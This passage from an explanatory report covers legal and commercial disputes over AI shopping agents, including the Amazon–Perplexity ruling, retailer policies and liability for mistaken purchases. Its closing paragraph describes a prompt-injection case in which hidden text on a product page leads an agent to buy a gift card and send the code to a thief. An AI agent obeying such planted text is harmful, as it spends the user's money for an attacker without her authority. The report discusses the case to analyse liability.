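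The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues, because the appeal concerned only a temporary ban. The judges decided that Amazon was unlikely to win under two particular laws, and *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they noted the limits of their decision. They did not order Amazon to admit agents, so it can still try to detect and block them. Rijo (2026) therefore goes too far in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by writing that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

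The decision may also help an unattended agent less than it helps Comet. The judges stressed that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly; the browser on the user's computer did. Duet works in Anthropic's cloud with its own browser, so a company's computer would contact the shop, perhaps hours after the user's last instruction. Amazon could then argue more strongly that the company, rather than the user, had gained access.

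### Who lets agents in

Companies have meanwhile set their own rules. The table combines Digiday's reporting from around Cyber Monday with PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (October 2026).

| Company | Rule for outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them, including Meta's Muse, but is reportedly reconsidering the block on Muse |
| United Airlines | Bans third-party personal agents from tasks such as booking flights |
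| Walmart | Plans to admit Muse on Walmart's conditions; in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket |
| Target | Changed its terms before a partnership with Gemini, and treats an agent's purchases as authorized by the shopper |
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |
| Tapestry, the owner of Coach | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout |

Amazon said Muse was unauthorized and broke its conditions of use. United's reason is that it believes automated actions could violate federal aviation and transportation rules.

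Retailers' main arguments are about security, fraud and control. In its lawsuit, Amazon described Perplexity's system as a security risk that covertly entered private accounts. Agents are also hard to distinguish from bots run by thieves. Retailers want the information they would get from a human visitor, and they have to handle the complaints. Mark Bieschke of the advertising agency RPA describes a customer who calls about a legitimate order because he forgot that his agent had placed it.

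Agent makers reply that customers may choose their own tools. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads. The appeals court had some sympathy for the argument about choice, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Agents could also make shopping easier for people with disabilities.

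Both sides have commercial motives. Amazon sells its own AI agents, and Perplexity wants to be where people start shopping. Amazon is also better placed than smaller shops to block agents, since 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases still ended on its site, according to PYMNTS. A smaller shop that blocks agents may lose the sale. The dispute over security would be easier to resolve if agents identified themselves, but that would also make them easier to block.

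### Who pays for the wrong tent?

Target's terms make the shopper responsible for mistaken purchases. One argument for this is that the shopper chose the agent, wrote its instructions and could have set a lower spending limit or required approval. But the shopper can't inspect the model or correct its faults, whereas the company that runs the agent can fix a fault for every user at once. That company could also spread the cost of mistakes across all runs. If one run in five ended in a wrong purchase, roughly the rate in Visa's test, and each return cost $10, covering the returns would add $2 to the average cost of a run.

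Banks worry that they will have to pay. NatWest and Bank of America are among those warning that agents could increase fraud and mistaken purchases, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, which cites Reuters. In the United States, federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, so liability depends heavily on whether a purchase was authorized. A bank can argue that a customer who gives an agent her card has authorized what it buys. She can answer that she authorized one tent for up to $200, and a signed mandate would help prove it. Target's terms apply to its customers but don't bind their banks. FINRA's warning that agents may exceed their users' authority raises the same problem for brokers.

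A business will find it harder to deny responsibility for an agent that deals with the public. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, Andon Labs would have trouble blaming Luna for a false promise to a customer.

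The hardest case is prompt injection. Suppose hidden text on a product page makes a shopper's agent buy a $190 gift card and send the code to a thief. The order comes from her agent, with a valid payment token and below her limit. Under the US act she could try to show that the order was not her act, much as she could with a forged signature, and the drafters mention hackers in this context. But nobody forged anything or stole her password. Her agent read a web page and placed an order, as she had set it up to do. A court would have to decide whether the order was still her act and, if it wasn't, whether the shop, the bank or the company behind the agent should have stopped it.
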